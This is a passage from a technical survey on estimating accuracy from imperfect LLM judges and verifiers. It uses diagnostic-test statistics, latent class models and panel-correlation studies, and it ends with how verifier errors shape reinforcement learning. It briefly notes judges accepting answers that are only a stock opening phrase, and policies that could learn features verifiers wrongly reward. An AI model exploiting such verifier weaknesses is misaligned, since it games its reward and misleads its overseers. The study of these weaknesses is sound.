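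Chen and colleagues also derive the most efficient estimator possible in this setting and show that, when verdicts are yes or no, a well-tuned PPI++ matches it in large samples. For such verdicts, the efficient estimator amounts to Begg and Greenes's correction, with the judge's verdict as the index test and the human label as the reference standard. It relies on the rows of the two-by-two table rather than the columns, which Rogan and Gladen's formula uses.

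The table compares the methods on the example, using the variance formulas in Chen and colleagues.

| Method | 95% interval around 46.2% |
|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±8.0 points |
| PPI | ±5.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.2 points |

Chen and colleagues proved that PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They used three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes each, and two language models as judges. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they used a random 10% of the votes as human labels and hid the rest.

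The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average, compared with 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. An interval 90 points wide is almost useless for telling which model people prefer. The judges' uncorrected win rates were worse, because in several comparisons their intervals never contained the true value. But even with PPI++, the judges seem to have added nothing, because the 41 to 49 human votes in each labelled sample would by themselves give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide for a win rate near 50%.

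When labels are this scarce, a little bias can be worth accepting. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keep each error rate within a plausible range calculated from the labelled sample so that the estimates don't drift to extreme values. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the alternatives. A version that treats answers separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were few.

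### The most a judge can save

How much a judge helps depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. With unlimited verdicts, the best unbiased method makes an estimate from n human labels as precise as one from n/(1 − ρ²) human labels alone. In the example, ρ² is 0.44, so 200 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give the same precision as about 355 human labels alone.

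Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on this gain. If the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can't cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

Suppose, for example, that a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge is also right about 900 of the answers. At best, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones, so only half of its rejections are right and ρ² is 0.44. In the worst case, it accepts every answer. It is still right 90% of the time, but its verdicts give no information about which answers are correct. A high rate of agreement with people therefore doesn't show that a judge will save any labels.

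Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, gains above a factor of two appeared only when leading models graded a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. The theorem assumes that people label a uniform random sample, and it doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, for example, the limit rises to a factor of four.

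Choi and colleagues found an even smaller reduction in human labels with the Rogan–Gladen formula. They had eight models grade one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairs of model and judge. Using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairs, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5, yet using it would have required four times as many human labels as checking a random sample of answers directly. The largest reduction, about 31%, came from GPT-5.5 grading the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

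This comparison favors the judge because it leaves out the work of finding enough correct and wrong answers for calibration. But it has little bearing on PPI++, which in large samples does at least as well as using the labels alone.

### Comparing two models

Developers often care less about a model's exact accuracy than about whether it beats another model. If a judge has the same error rates for both, its raw verdicts shrink the difference by a factor of J but keep the right sign. Dorner and colleagues show that the sign can flip when the error rates differ. Suppose the judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions itself, gets 84 right, and marks other models by whether they agree with it. A model that gets the same 84 right and 6 more disagrees with the judge on those 6, so it scores 94. A better model that gets the same 84 right and 10 more scores only 90. Among models that get everything the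 judge gets right and more, this scoring exactly reverses the true ranking.

With the Rogan–Gladen formula, a developer might be able to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

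| | Math | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

With a shared calibration, the correction ranked the wrong model first in biology with high confidence, and the error was larger than with no correction. The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's biology answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them as a warning sign. This advice has limits, because in math the shared calibration produced a false winner even though the interval for the difference in J included zero. PPI++ did best, but it overstated Gemma's lead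 in biology, and its interval missed the true value.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gives a formula for the error when a developer calibrates a judge on an old version of an agent and reuses the result for a new one:

error = [θ × (change in sensitivity) + (1 − θ) × (change in false positive rate)] / J

Here θ is the new version's true accuracy and J is the judge's value on the old version. In the earlier example, the true accuracy was 36.4%, and the judge's false positive rate had risen from 30% to 40%. The error is 0.636 × 0.10/0.65, or 9.8 points, which is the gap between the corrected estimate of 46.2% and the true 36.4%. If the old version had the same true accuracy, the judge would have passed 53.6% of its answers. The raw verdicts would then show a false improvement of 6.4 points, and the correction would increase it to 9.8.

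Li measured this on 20 pairs of successive agent versions that tried to fix 250 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs each project's tests to decide whether a fix works. Reusing the old version's calibration raised the comparison error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of this increase may be noise in the estimated error rates, which the formula also divides by J. But the judges were also systematically more likely to accept failed fixes from more capable agents, presumably because those fixes looked more convincing. The same pattern appeared in a follow-up with eight configurations of a different agent.

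### Spectrum effects

A judge that treats every piece of work the same way can still have different error rates for two agents, because agents differ in the kind of work they produce. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, assume that the judge's verdict depends only on what an agent did and whether it succeeded, not on which agent it was. They cite an earlier analysis of web agents, which they did not rerun, in which three judges recognized 84 to 88% of successes among the shortest runs but 18 to 48% among the longest.

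Suppose a judge accepts 85% of successful short runs and 35% of successful long ones, and rejects 90% of failures. A developer calibrates it on an agent for which 80% of successful runs are short, and finds a sensitivity of 75%. A second agent succeeds half the time, but only 20% of its successful runs are short, so the judge's sensitivity for it is 45%. The judge accepts 27.5% of the second agent's runs, from which the formula estimates an accuracy of 26.9%, although the true accuracy is 50%.

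Doctors call this a spectrum effect, one of the two faults that Ransohoff and Feinstein described in 1978. A blood marker for bowel cancer detects large, advanced tumors more easily than small ones. Its sensitivity in hospital patients therefore overstates how well it would work in screening, even with the same marker and laboratory. Specificity can also change with the mix of people without the cancer, for instance if more of them have another illness that raises the marker. The judge's sensitivity is likewise lower for long runs, as the marker's is for small tumors.

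Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula with the judge's exact average error rates for the calibration data. The largest bias was still 24.5 percentage points, and the method never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. The agents were partly synthetic, so the size of the bias may not be typical. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) found a milder version of the problem with real judges choosing the better of two answers. Error rates from the full set of questions made the correction overshoot on easier subsets, but the judges' ranking stayed largely the same.

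*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that collecting more calibration data of the same kind narrows the interval, but the result still depends on the assumption that the judge makes the same errors on the outputs of interest. Measuring error rates separately for each kind of run could help, but it takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided runs into 48 kinds by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 calibration labels, the average error was 18.8 points, and with 4,800 it was still 7.7.

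Having people check a random 12% of each agent's own runs worked much better, reducing the average error to about 2 points. The estimator predicts success from the judge's verdict and the features of the run, then corrects the predictions using the checked runs, each weighted by one over its chance of being checked. Because the evaluator sets those chances, the estimate is unbiased even if the prediction model is wrong. However, the human labels must be correct, and people must label some of each new agent's runs.

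Li also recommends checking the current outputs of both versions, but found that adding the judge to such an audit helped little. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge narrowed the interval for the difference between two versions by only 5%.

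## Estimating error rates when nothing is trusted

The Rogan–Gladen formula requires the error rates of the reference standard. Measuring those rates requires a better standard, which is often unavailable. A latent class model instead treats the true status as unobserved and infers both it and each test's error rates from how often several imperfect tests agree.

### Counting the unknowns

Of the same 10,000 people, 1,000 are ill. The index test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and the reference standard has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. If the two tests make errors independently, a researcher who doesn't know who is ill sees this table.

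| | Reference positive | Reference negative |
|---|---|---|
| Index positive | 765 | 935 |
| Index negative | 585 | 7,715 |

The four counts add up to 10,000, so only three are free to vary, but there are five unknowns: the prevalence, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. Many combinations therefore fit the table perfectly, and the true combination fits no better than these. For example, the prevalence is 13.5% and the index test's sensitivity is 56.7% if the reference standard never errs, but the prevalence is 17% and the reference standard's sensitivity is 45% if the index test never errs.

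*Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens*, a study of 93 wound samples, had this problem. With only a genetic test and a bacterial culture, the estimates depended on the program's starting values. The researchers could interpret the results only after adding a third test, a Gram stain.

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that a second population can supply the missing information. Suppose the researcher also applies both tests to 10,000 people at a specialist clinic, half of whom are ill.

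| | Reference positive | Reference negative |
|---|---|---|
| Index positive | 3,625 | 875 |
| Index negative | 1,125 | 4,375 |

If the reference standard never erred, the index test's sensitivity would be 56.7% in the first population and 76.3% in this one. If the index test never erred, the reference standard's sensitivity would be 45% in one population and 80.6% in the other. Anyone who assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations can therefore conclude that neither test is perfect.

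The rest is algebra. Between the two populations, the share of positive index tests rises by 28 points (from 17% to 45%), and the share of positive reference tests rises by 34 points. Each rise equals the test's J multiplied by the difference in prevalence. Within a population, independent errors also mean that the two tests are correlated only because both respond to the disease. Their covariance, which is the share of people positive on both tests minus the product of the two positive shares, equals the two Js multiplied together and by θ(1 − θ), where θ is the prevalence. It is 0.05355 in the first population and 0.14875 in the second. Dividing each covariance by the product of the two rises, 0.28 × 0.34, cancels the Js:

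θ₁(1 − θ₁) = 0.5625 × (θ₂ − θ₁)²

θ₂(1 − θ₂) = 1.5625 × (θ₂ − θ₁)²

One solution is a prevalence of 10% in the first population and 50% in the second. The J values are then 0.28/0.4 = 0.70 and 0.34/0.4 = 0.85, and the positive shares give the correct sensitivities and specificities. The other solution is 90% and 50%, with both tests worse than chance. The two solutions differ only in which group is called "ill" and which "healthy", so no amount of data can distinguish them. Hui and Walter choose between them using prior knowledge, for instance that the standard test is better than chance.

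The same counting applies to other designs if each test has the same error rates in every population.

| Tests | Populations | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 |

A unique solution requires enough observed frequencies, but having enough doesn't guarantee one. If two tests are used in two populations with equal prevalence, the second table has the same expected frequencies as the first, so infinitely many solutions remain.

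### Two tuberculosis tests

Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. They used data from 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people in a study at a Missouri sanatorium. They estimated prevalence at 2.7% in the first group and 71.7% in the second. The estimated false positive rates were 0.7% for Mantoux and 1.6% for Tine, and the estimated false negative rates were 3.4% for Mantoux and 3.1% for Tine.

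In 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, one test missed 3.0% and the other 3.3%, close to the estimates. This is reassuring about shared misses, but shared false positives can't be checked in patients who all have the disease. Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Two skin tests for the same infection don't fit that description well, because a person who reacts to one for some other reason might also react to the other.

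The model also added little here. Treating Mantoux as perfect gives Tine a false positive rate of 1.7% in the school district and a false negative rate of 3.4% in the sanatorium. Hui and Walter acknowledge that this simpler method is adequate when the prevalences are so extreme. Their model is meant for cases where no such populations exist.

### Using a model's scores to make two populations

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, apply the Hui–Walter design to AI predictions. They check whether a model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the cases it scores at 80% are truly positive. The only labels come from annotators who make mistakes. With two annotators, Hanada and Futami split the cases into a low-score and a high-score group, which serve as the two populations. They solve for the annotators' error rates and use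 those to correct the labels. On partly synthetic benchmarks, the corrected calibration error closely tracked the error calculated from true labels.

The score doesn't have to be well calibrated, as long as the two groups differ in prevalence. But the annotators must have the same error rates in both groups, which is doubtful when obvious cases get high scores and are also easy to label. Suppose the prevalence is 10% in the low-score group and 50% in the high-score group, and the annotators have the error rates of the two tests above, except that their sensitivities fall from 80% and 90% in the high-score group to 60% and 70% in the low-score group. The method's estimates are then 5.2% for the prevalence in the low-score group, about half the true figure, and 82% for the first annotator's sensitivity. The six estimates reproduce the six frequencies exactly, so checking the fit would not reveal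 the mistake. The spectrum effect causes this error, and it applies equally to schoolchildren and sanatorium patients.

### Three raters and no answer key

With three tests, one population is enough to estimate the error rates. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published an algorithm for this kind of problem, in which several raters classify the same cases and nobody knows the right answers. *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005) sets out the algorithm's steps for three tests.

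Suppose raters A, B and C each accept or reject 200 answers. A and B are right 90% of the time, C is right 60% of the time, and half the answers are correct. The second column shows the counts if the raters' errors are independent.

| Who accepted the answer | Answers | Majority vote | Chance correct, first round | Chance correct, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 49 | Correct | 99.5% | 99.2% |
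| A and B | 33 | Correct | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| C and one of A or B | 18 | Correct | 67% | 60% |
| Only A or only B | 18 | Wrong | 33% | 40% |
| Only C | 33 | Wrong | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Nobody | 49 | Wrong | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The algorithm needs a starting guess, and the majority vote is a convenient one. It says that 100 answers are correct. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Compare each rater with the current guess. A and B each accept 91 of the 100 supposedly correct answers, and C accepts 67. The same numbers apply to rejecting the wrong ones.
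2. Use these rates and Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that each answer is correct. If A and C accept an answer and B rejects it, the votes of A and B cancel. The odds are then C's alone, 67 to 33.
3. Recalculate each rater's rates, counting each answer as partly correct and partly wrong. C's sensitivity is now 49 × 0.995 + 18 × 0.67 + 33 × 0.019, divided by 100, or 61.5%. The figure for A and B is 90.1%.
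4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

C's rate falls from 67% to 61.5%, then 60.3%, then 60.1%, and settles at 60%. A and B settle at 90%. The majority vote had overstated all three rates because each rater's own vote counted toward it.

The pattern of agreement shows which raters are more accurate. A and B agree on 82% of the answers, while C agrees with each of them on 58%, not much more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. If errors are independent, raters can agree more often than chance only if their answers depend on the truth, so A and B must be the more accurate raters.

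### When shared errors look like accuracy

The same 200 answers have another explanation. Suppose C is always right, and A and B are right only 58% of the time but tend to make the same mistakes. Of the 100 answers that C accepts, A and B each accept 58 and both reject the same 33, compared with about 18 if their errors were independent. Every count in the table is the same as before, so the algorithm would still report that A and B are right 90% of the time and that C is the weak rater.

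Pepe and Janes derived formulas that show where the error enters. When half of the cases are positive, as here, rater A's estimated sensitivity is

share of answers A accepts + √[cov(A,B) × cov(A,C) / cov(B,C)]

where cov is the covariance between two raters' verdicts. In the example this is 0.5 + √(0.16 × 0.04/0.04), or 90%. Mistakes that A and B share increase cov(A,B), which raises the estimates for both of them. For C the same covariance is in the denominator, so the estimate for C falls. An independent rater thus looks worse because two others copy each other.

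Pepe and Janes tested the model on 666 people who had three hearing tests and whose true hearing status was known. The model estimated that 54% had impaired hearing, but the true figure was 42%. The table compares the tests' true error rates with the model's approximate estimates, recalculated from the response frequencies in the paper.

| | True sensitivity | Estimated sensitivity | True false positive rate | Estimated false positive rate |
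|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 66% | 84% | 40% | 13% |
| Test 2 | 63% | 76% | 36% | 13% |
| Test 3 | 75% | 90% | 54% | 31% |

All three tests were poor, with a Youden's J between 0.21 and 0.27, but the model made them look fairly good. It estimated at least a 78% chance of impairment for anyone with two or more positive results. Defining impairment that way would have misclassified 42% of the people with normal hearing and 30% of those with impaired hearing. Once the true status was known, a statistical test clearly rejected the model's assumption that the tests' errors were independent. Three tests can't reveal this problem without the true status, because the model's seven unknowns can fit the seven frequencies exactly.

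Another objection is that nobody defines the disease, so the model's "positive" class is whatever the tests have in common. If three language-model judges all favor confident writing, that class could be answers that sound right rather than answers that are right. Pepe and Janes advised against latent class analysis in general in their working paper. In the published abstract of *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they are milder, asking researchers to justify their assumptions about dependence with a clear clinical definition of the disease and knowledge of how the tests work.

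### Can more tests reveal the dependence?

With four or more tests, some frequencies are left over after estimating prevalence and error rates, and a researcher can use them to estimate how errors depend on each other. One model might give each patient a severity that affects all the tests, while another might assume that some patients are so clear-cut that no test gets them wrong. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that assuming the wrong form of dependence can bias estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, yet with few tests, comparisons of fit may not distinguish the wrong model from the right one. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, an article on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, distinguishing them is typically very difficult with ten tests or fewer, and few studies have even ten.

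Some studies support the assumption of conditional independence. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* compared ways of reading a gene variant, found no convincing evidence of correlated errors, and noted that several investigations had found independence reasonable. A gene variant is a favorable case because it is clearly defined and has no mild or severe form. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* lists the usual reasons for dependence as tests that measure the same substance and diseases whose severity affects every test. Failure to find correlated errors is also weaker evidence of independence than it sounds. *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, by Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, reports problems with using tests of fit to detect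 relevant violations of the model's assumptions.

### Asking one model ten times

A developer can easily have the same language model judge the same answer many times. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested whether such repeated ratings are independent. Seven open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judged whether responses to 250 reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. Each model rated every response ten times under each of three prompts, one of which withheld the reference answer, for 52,500 judgments in all. Human labels served as the ground truth.

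The ratings were strongly correlated. If ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same response, *N* ratings are equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. On the 150 questions where about half the responses were correct, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Adding more ratings hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ. For the largest model, ten ratings were equivalent to 1.34 independent ones, and infinitely many would be equivalent to 1.39.

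Zhang and Martinez then fitted a standard latent class model, which treats the ten ratings as independent, in 42 settings (seven models, three prompts and two sets of questions). It underestimated the judge's total error rate, the sum of its false positive and false negative rates, in all 42, by a median of 0.31. Its 95% intervals for the false positive rate never contained the value calculated from the human labels. A judge that repeats its verdicts accepts most responses either all ten times or never, and the model treats this consistency as accuracy, much as it does with A and B.

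Their alternative, a beta-binomial model, lets each response have its own chance of acceptance and adds one parameter, ρ, for the correlation. On the balanced questions, its intervals for both the prevalence and the false positive rate contained the values calculated from human labels in 19 of 21 settings. But the intervals for the false positive rate were 53 percentage points wide on average, so they are not very informative. In simulations with a true total error rate of 0.25, the model still underestimated that rate by about 0.10 when ρ was 0.75 and by about 0.19 when ρ was 0.90. Many of the correlations in the real data were in that range.

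The extra parameter also requires more ratings. With four ratings per response, a prevalence of 50%, a false positive rate of 15%, a false negative rate of 10% and ρ = 0.5 produce exactly the same data as a prevalence of 25%, a false positive rate of 38%, a false negative rate of 5% and ρ = 0.71. In theory, five ratings are enough to tell almost all parameter values apart, but the simulations show this guarantee is weak in practice.

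### Panels of different models

Judges built from different models can also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges err together when choosing the better of two responses. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompt styles each. On 1,133 pairs of responses with trusted labels, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. By the same formula, the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

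The more accurate judges were less independent. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93% of 400 pairs, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different providers did not help much, since the error correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models.

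These correlations would cause a latent class model that assumes independent errors to badly underestimate error rates. Suppose three judges each err on 8% of pairs, with an error correlation of 0.56, and each of the two responses is equally likely to be the better one. Any two judges then agree on 93.5% of pairs. From that agreement, the model would estimate that each judge errs on about 3.4% of pairs, less than half the true rate.

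Shared errors also affect comparisons between AI systems. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs and tested whether one group of responses was better than another. In one category of questions, the result was significant in 79% of the sets when every vote counted as a separate observation and in 52% when each pair counted once.

The effective number of judges measures precision and is a poor basis for choosing a panel. Combining six frontier models with five open-weight ones raised it to 3.8, but the majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone. Hossain and colleagues also found that when a small group of judges shares a weakness, the measured correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable.

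A latent class model can still be useful for combining answers, even if its error rates are wrong. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) had nine small language models answer 1,560 questions and weighted their answers with a version of Dawid and Skene's algorithm. The combination was right on 76.9% of the questions, about two points more than the best single model, and weights fitted to known answers did not do significantly better. Rozza and colleagues caution that the estimated reliabilities need not equal the models' true accuracies. That matters more for estimating error rates, which have to be right, than for weighting votes, which takes only a reasonable idea of which models to favor.

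### Modeling the dependence between judges

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) adds a parameter for each pair of judges that describes how strongly they tend to vote together. If this tendency is the same for correct and wrong answers, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the correlations. If it differs, the best rule also depends on which judges agree with each other.

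Balasubramanian and colleagues illustrate the second case with judges who each accept half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones. The judges nearly all vote the same way on a correct answer (the positive class), whether to accept or reject it, and split on a wrong one. A method that assumes independence gets no information from these votes, but one that uses the amount of agreement makes almost no mistakes if there are enough judges. The example is artificial, but the researchers prove a similar result for judges who are individually better than chance. They also report better results than classical methods on relevance, toxicity and summarization tasks with six judges.

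This flexibility adds unknowns, so the model needs more judges. With three judges, the version with the same couplings for both classes has ten unknowns and only seven frequencies. It needs at least four judges to have as many frequencies as unknowns (15 of each), and the version with different couplings needs at least five (31 of each). Even with enough judges, Albert and Dodd's warning applies, because another form of dependence might fit equally well.

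Prior information can also reduce the number of unknowns. If earlier studies established the reference standard's sensitivity and specificity, two tests in one population leave three unknowns for three frequencies, the case that Rogan and Gladen's formula covers. But the estimates can be very sensitive to the assumed values. In the first table of this section, assuming that the reference standard has a specificity of 93% instead of 95% raises the index test's estimated sensitivity from 80% to 99%, even though both assumptions fit the table perfectly.

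### Bounds without independence

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that if language models' errors may depend on each other in any way, a panel's votes reveal nothing about prevalence, the true share of positive cases, without outside information. Any set of votes could have come from models that respond in exactly the same way to positive and negative cases, and prevalence could then be anything from 0 to 100%. Adding models or repeating prompts doesn't change this. Neither does assuming that positive cases get at least as many positive votes as negative ones, because the two could still get the same number.

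Useful bounds require a minimum accuracy from outside. If a model calls a share *m* of cases positive, and its sensitivity is at least *a* and its specificity at least *b*, then

(*m* + *b* − 1)/*b* ≤ prevalence ≤ *m*/*a*

The upper bound assumes that the model has no false positives, and the lower bound assumes that it has no false negatives.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer illustrate this with 1,000 chatbot responses that experts had checked for toxicity, 65% of which were toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2%. If its sensitivity and specificity are at least their measured values of 79.5% and 87.1%, the prevalence is between 49.7% and 70.7%. Allowing for sampling error in those two values widens the range to between 46.8% and 74.4%. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 also rated the responses, but adding them didn't narrow the range because they were less accurate. Using only the number of models that flagged each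 response, and not which ones, widened the first range to between 34.8% and 73.1%.

### What has to come from outside

A small set of verified cases is the most dependable source of outside information. In the example with 200 answers, the two explanations differ most on the 33 answers that only C accepted. The expected number of correct answers among these is less than one if A and B are the good raters, but all 33 are correct if C is always right. Checking five of them would almost certainly show which explanation is closer to the truth.

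A more thorough approach would be to verify a few randomly chosen answers from each of the eight voting patterns and scale up the results to all answers with that pattern. This is Begg and Greenes's correction, with the voting pattern treated as the test result. It needs no assumption about shared errors, and it settles what "correct" means, because the person who checks the answers decides. But the checker's verdicts have to be right, and a language model that shares the panel's mistakes would leave them undetected.

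Albert and Dodd (2008), in *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters*, studied latent class models with some verified cases. According to NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, they found that with even a small percentage of verified cases, the estimated error rates no longer varied much with the assumed form of dependence.

Zhang and Martinez found something similar for prevalence. Where the judge was better than chance, revealing the true labels of 10% of the responses reduced the average error in the estimated prevalence from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points. Where the judge was at or below chance, the error fell from 27.3 to 4.0 points. Zhang and Martinez acknowledge that these gains are too optimistic, because they chose the labelled responses so that the share of correct ones matched the full set. In some runs, this matching gave an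 error of about three points with only five to seven labels. A random sample of seven, used alone, would typically be off by about 15 points if half the responses were correct.

The labels didn't help identify which individual responses were correct. If a judge accepts correct and wrong responses almost equally often, its ten ratings of a response contain little information about whether it is correct, and labels on other responses can't add any. To estimate only a pass rate, Zhang and Martinez recommend prediction-powered inference, because it makes no assumption about how the judge errs.

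## What a verifier's errors do to reinforcement learning

In RLVR, the verifier's verdicts are used as rewards, so its mistakes change the model itself, whereas a judge's mistakes in scoring a finished model make the score wrong. The effect of the verifier's mistakes depends partly on whether it mostly rejects right answers or mostly accepts wrong ones.

Programs that check an answer against a key err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the mathematics answers these checkers accept are correct. But in an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct and had usually been rejected because they differed from the key in language, formatting or notation. The rate of wrongful rejection also depends heavily on the checker's settings. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of mathematically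 equivalent answers.

Test suites mostly err in the other direction, accepting wrong programs because a few tests can't catch every bug. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, running 80 times as many tests lowered models' pass rates by as much as 28.9%. Language-model judges also tend to accept wrong answers. Llama-3-70B accepted answers that were only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time.

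There are exceptions, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends on what a checker tests and who built it. When language models wrote new tests to repair weak test suites, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. One reward model for mathematics rejected 39.2% of correct answers and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones.

### Rewards on hard problems

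Suppose a verifier has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%, so that J is 0.9, and the policy gets 5% of a set of hard problems right. Of 10,000 answers, 500 are right, and the verifier accepts 475 of them. It also accepts 475 of the 9,500 wrong ones, so half the rewards go to wrong answers. Once the policy is right half the time, only 5% of the rewards go to wrong answers. The positive predictive value of a medical test depends on prevalence in the same way.

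A policy that starts with only 5% of its answers right can still learn when the verifier rewards 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. In groups of eight answers, the average advantage of a right answer is then about 2.1 higher than that of a wrong one, compared with 2.5 under a perfect verifier. This assumes that the wrong answers the verifier accepts share no feature that the policy could learn to repeat.

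### Why the sign of J matters

If θ is the share of the policy's answers that are right, the average reward is

θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × false positive rate = false positive rate + J × θ

This is the equation behind the Rogan–Gladen formula, rearranged. In the example, it gives 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 9.5%, which matches the 950 accepted answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, which cancels the false positive rate because it is the same for every answer. The policy gets more reward by being right more often if J is positive, and by being wrong more often if J is negative.

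Rad and colleagues derive an equation for how accuracy on a problem changes during training. The verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones by a margin of J, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. The average advantage of a right answer is therefore J/σ higher than that of a wrong one. An update also needs both right and wrong answers to compare, which contributes a factor of θ(1 − θ). A second such factor appears because a probability close to 0 or 1 barely moves when the model's internal scores change. With η as the learning rate, the result is

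dθ/dt = η × (J/σ) × θ²(1 − θ)²

Everything on the right side of the equation except J is positive as long as the policy is sometimes correct and sometimes wrong. Accuracy therefore rises toward 100% if J is above zero, has no trend if J is zero, and falls toward 0% if J is below zero. The equation also implies that training can't teach the policy to solve a problem it never gets right.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the verdicts of the problems' test suites as correct, then flipped them at random at set rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

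| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed around J = 0, as the equation predicts. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer answers, which the training program cuts off and scores as zero, and that these extra false negatives would push J down further.

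The theory also implies that training reaches the same final accuracy for every positive J, only at different speeds. The experiment can't confirm this, because the runs with a positive J stopped at accuracies between 14.6% and 20.8%. Rad and colleagues show that the prediction changes if training includes a KL penalty, a common term that pulls the policy back toward its starting point. Accuracy then settles at a level that depends on J. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments with such a penalty and a fixed amount of training in which random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

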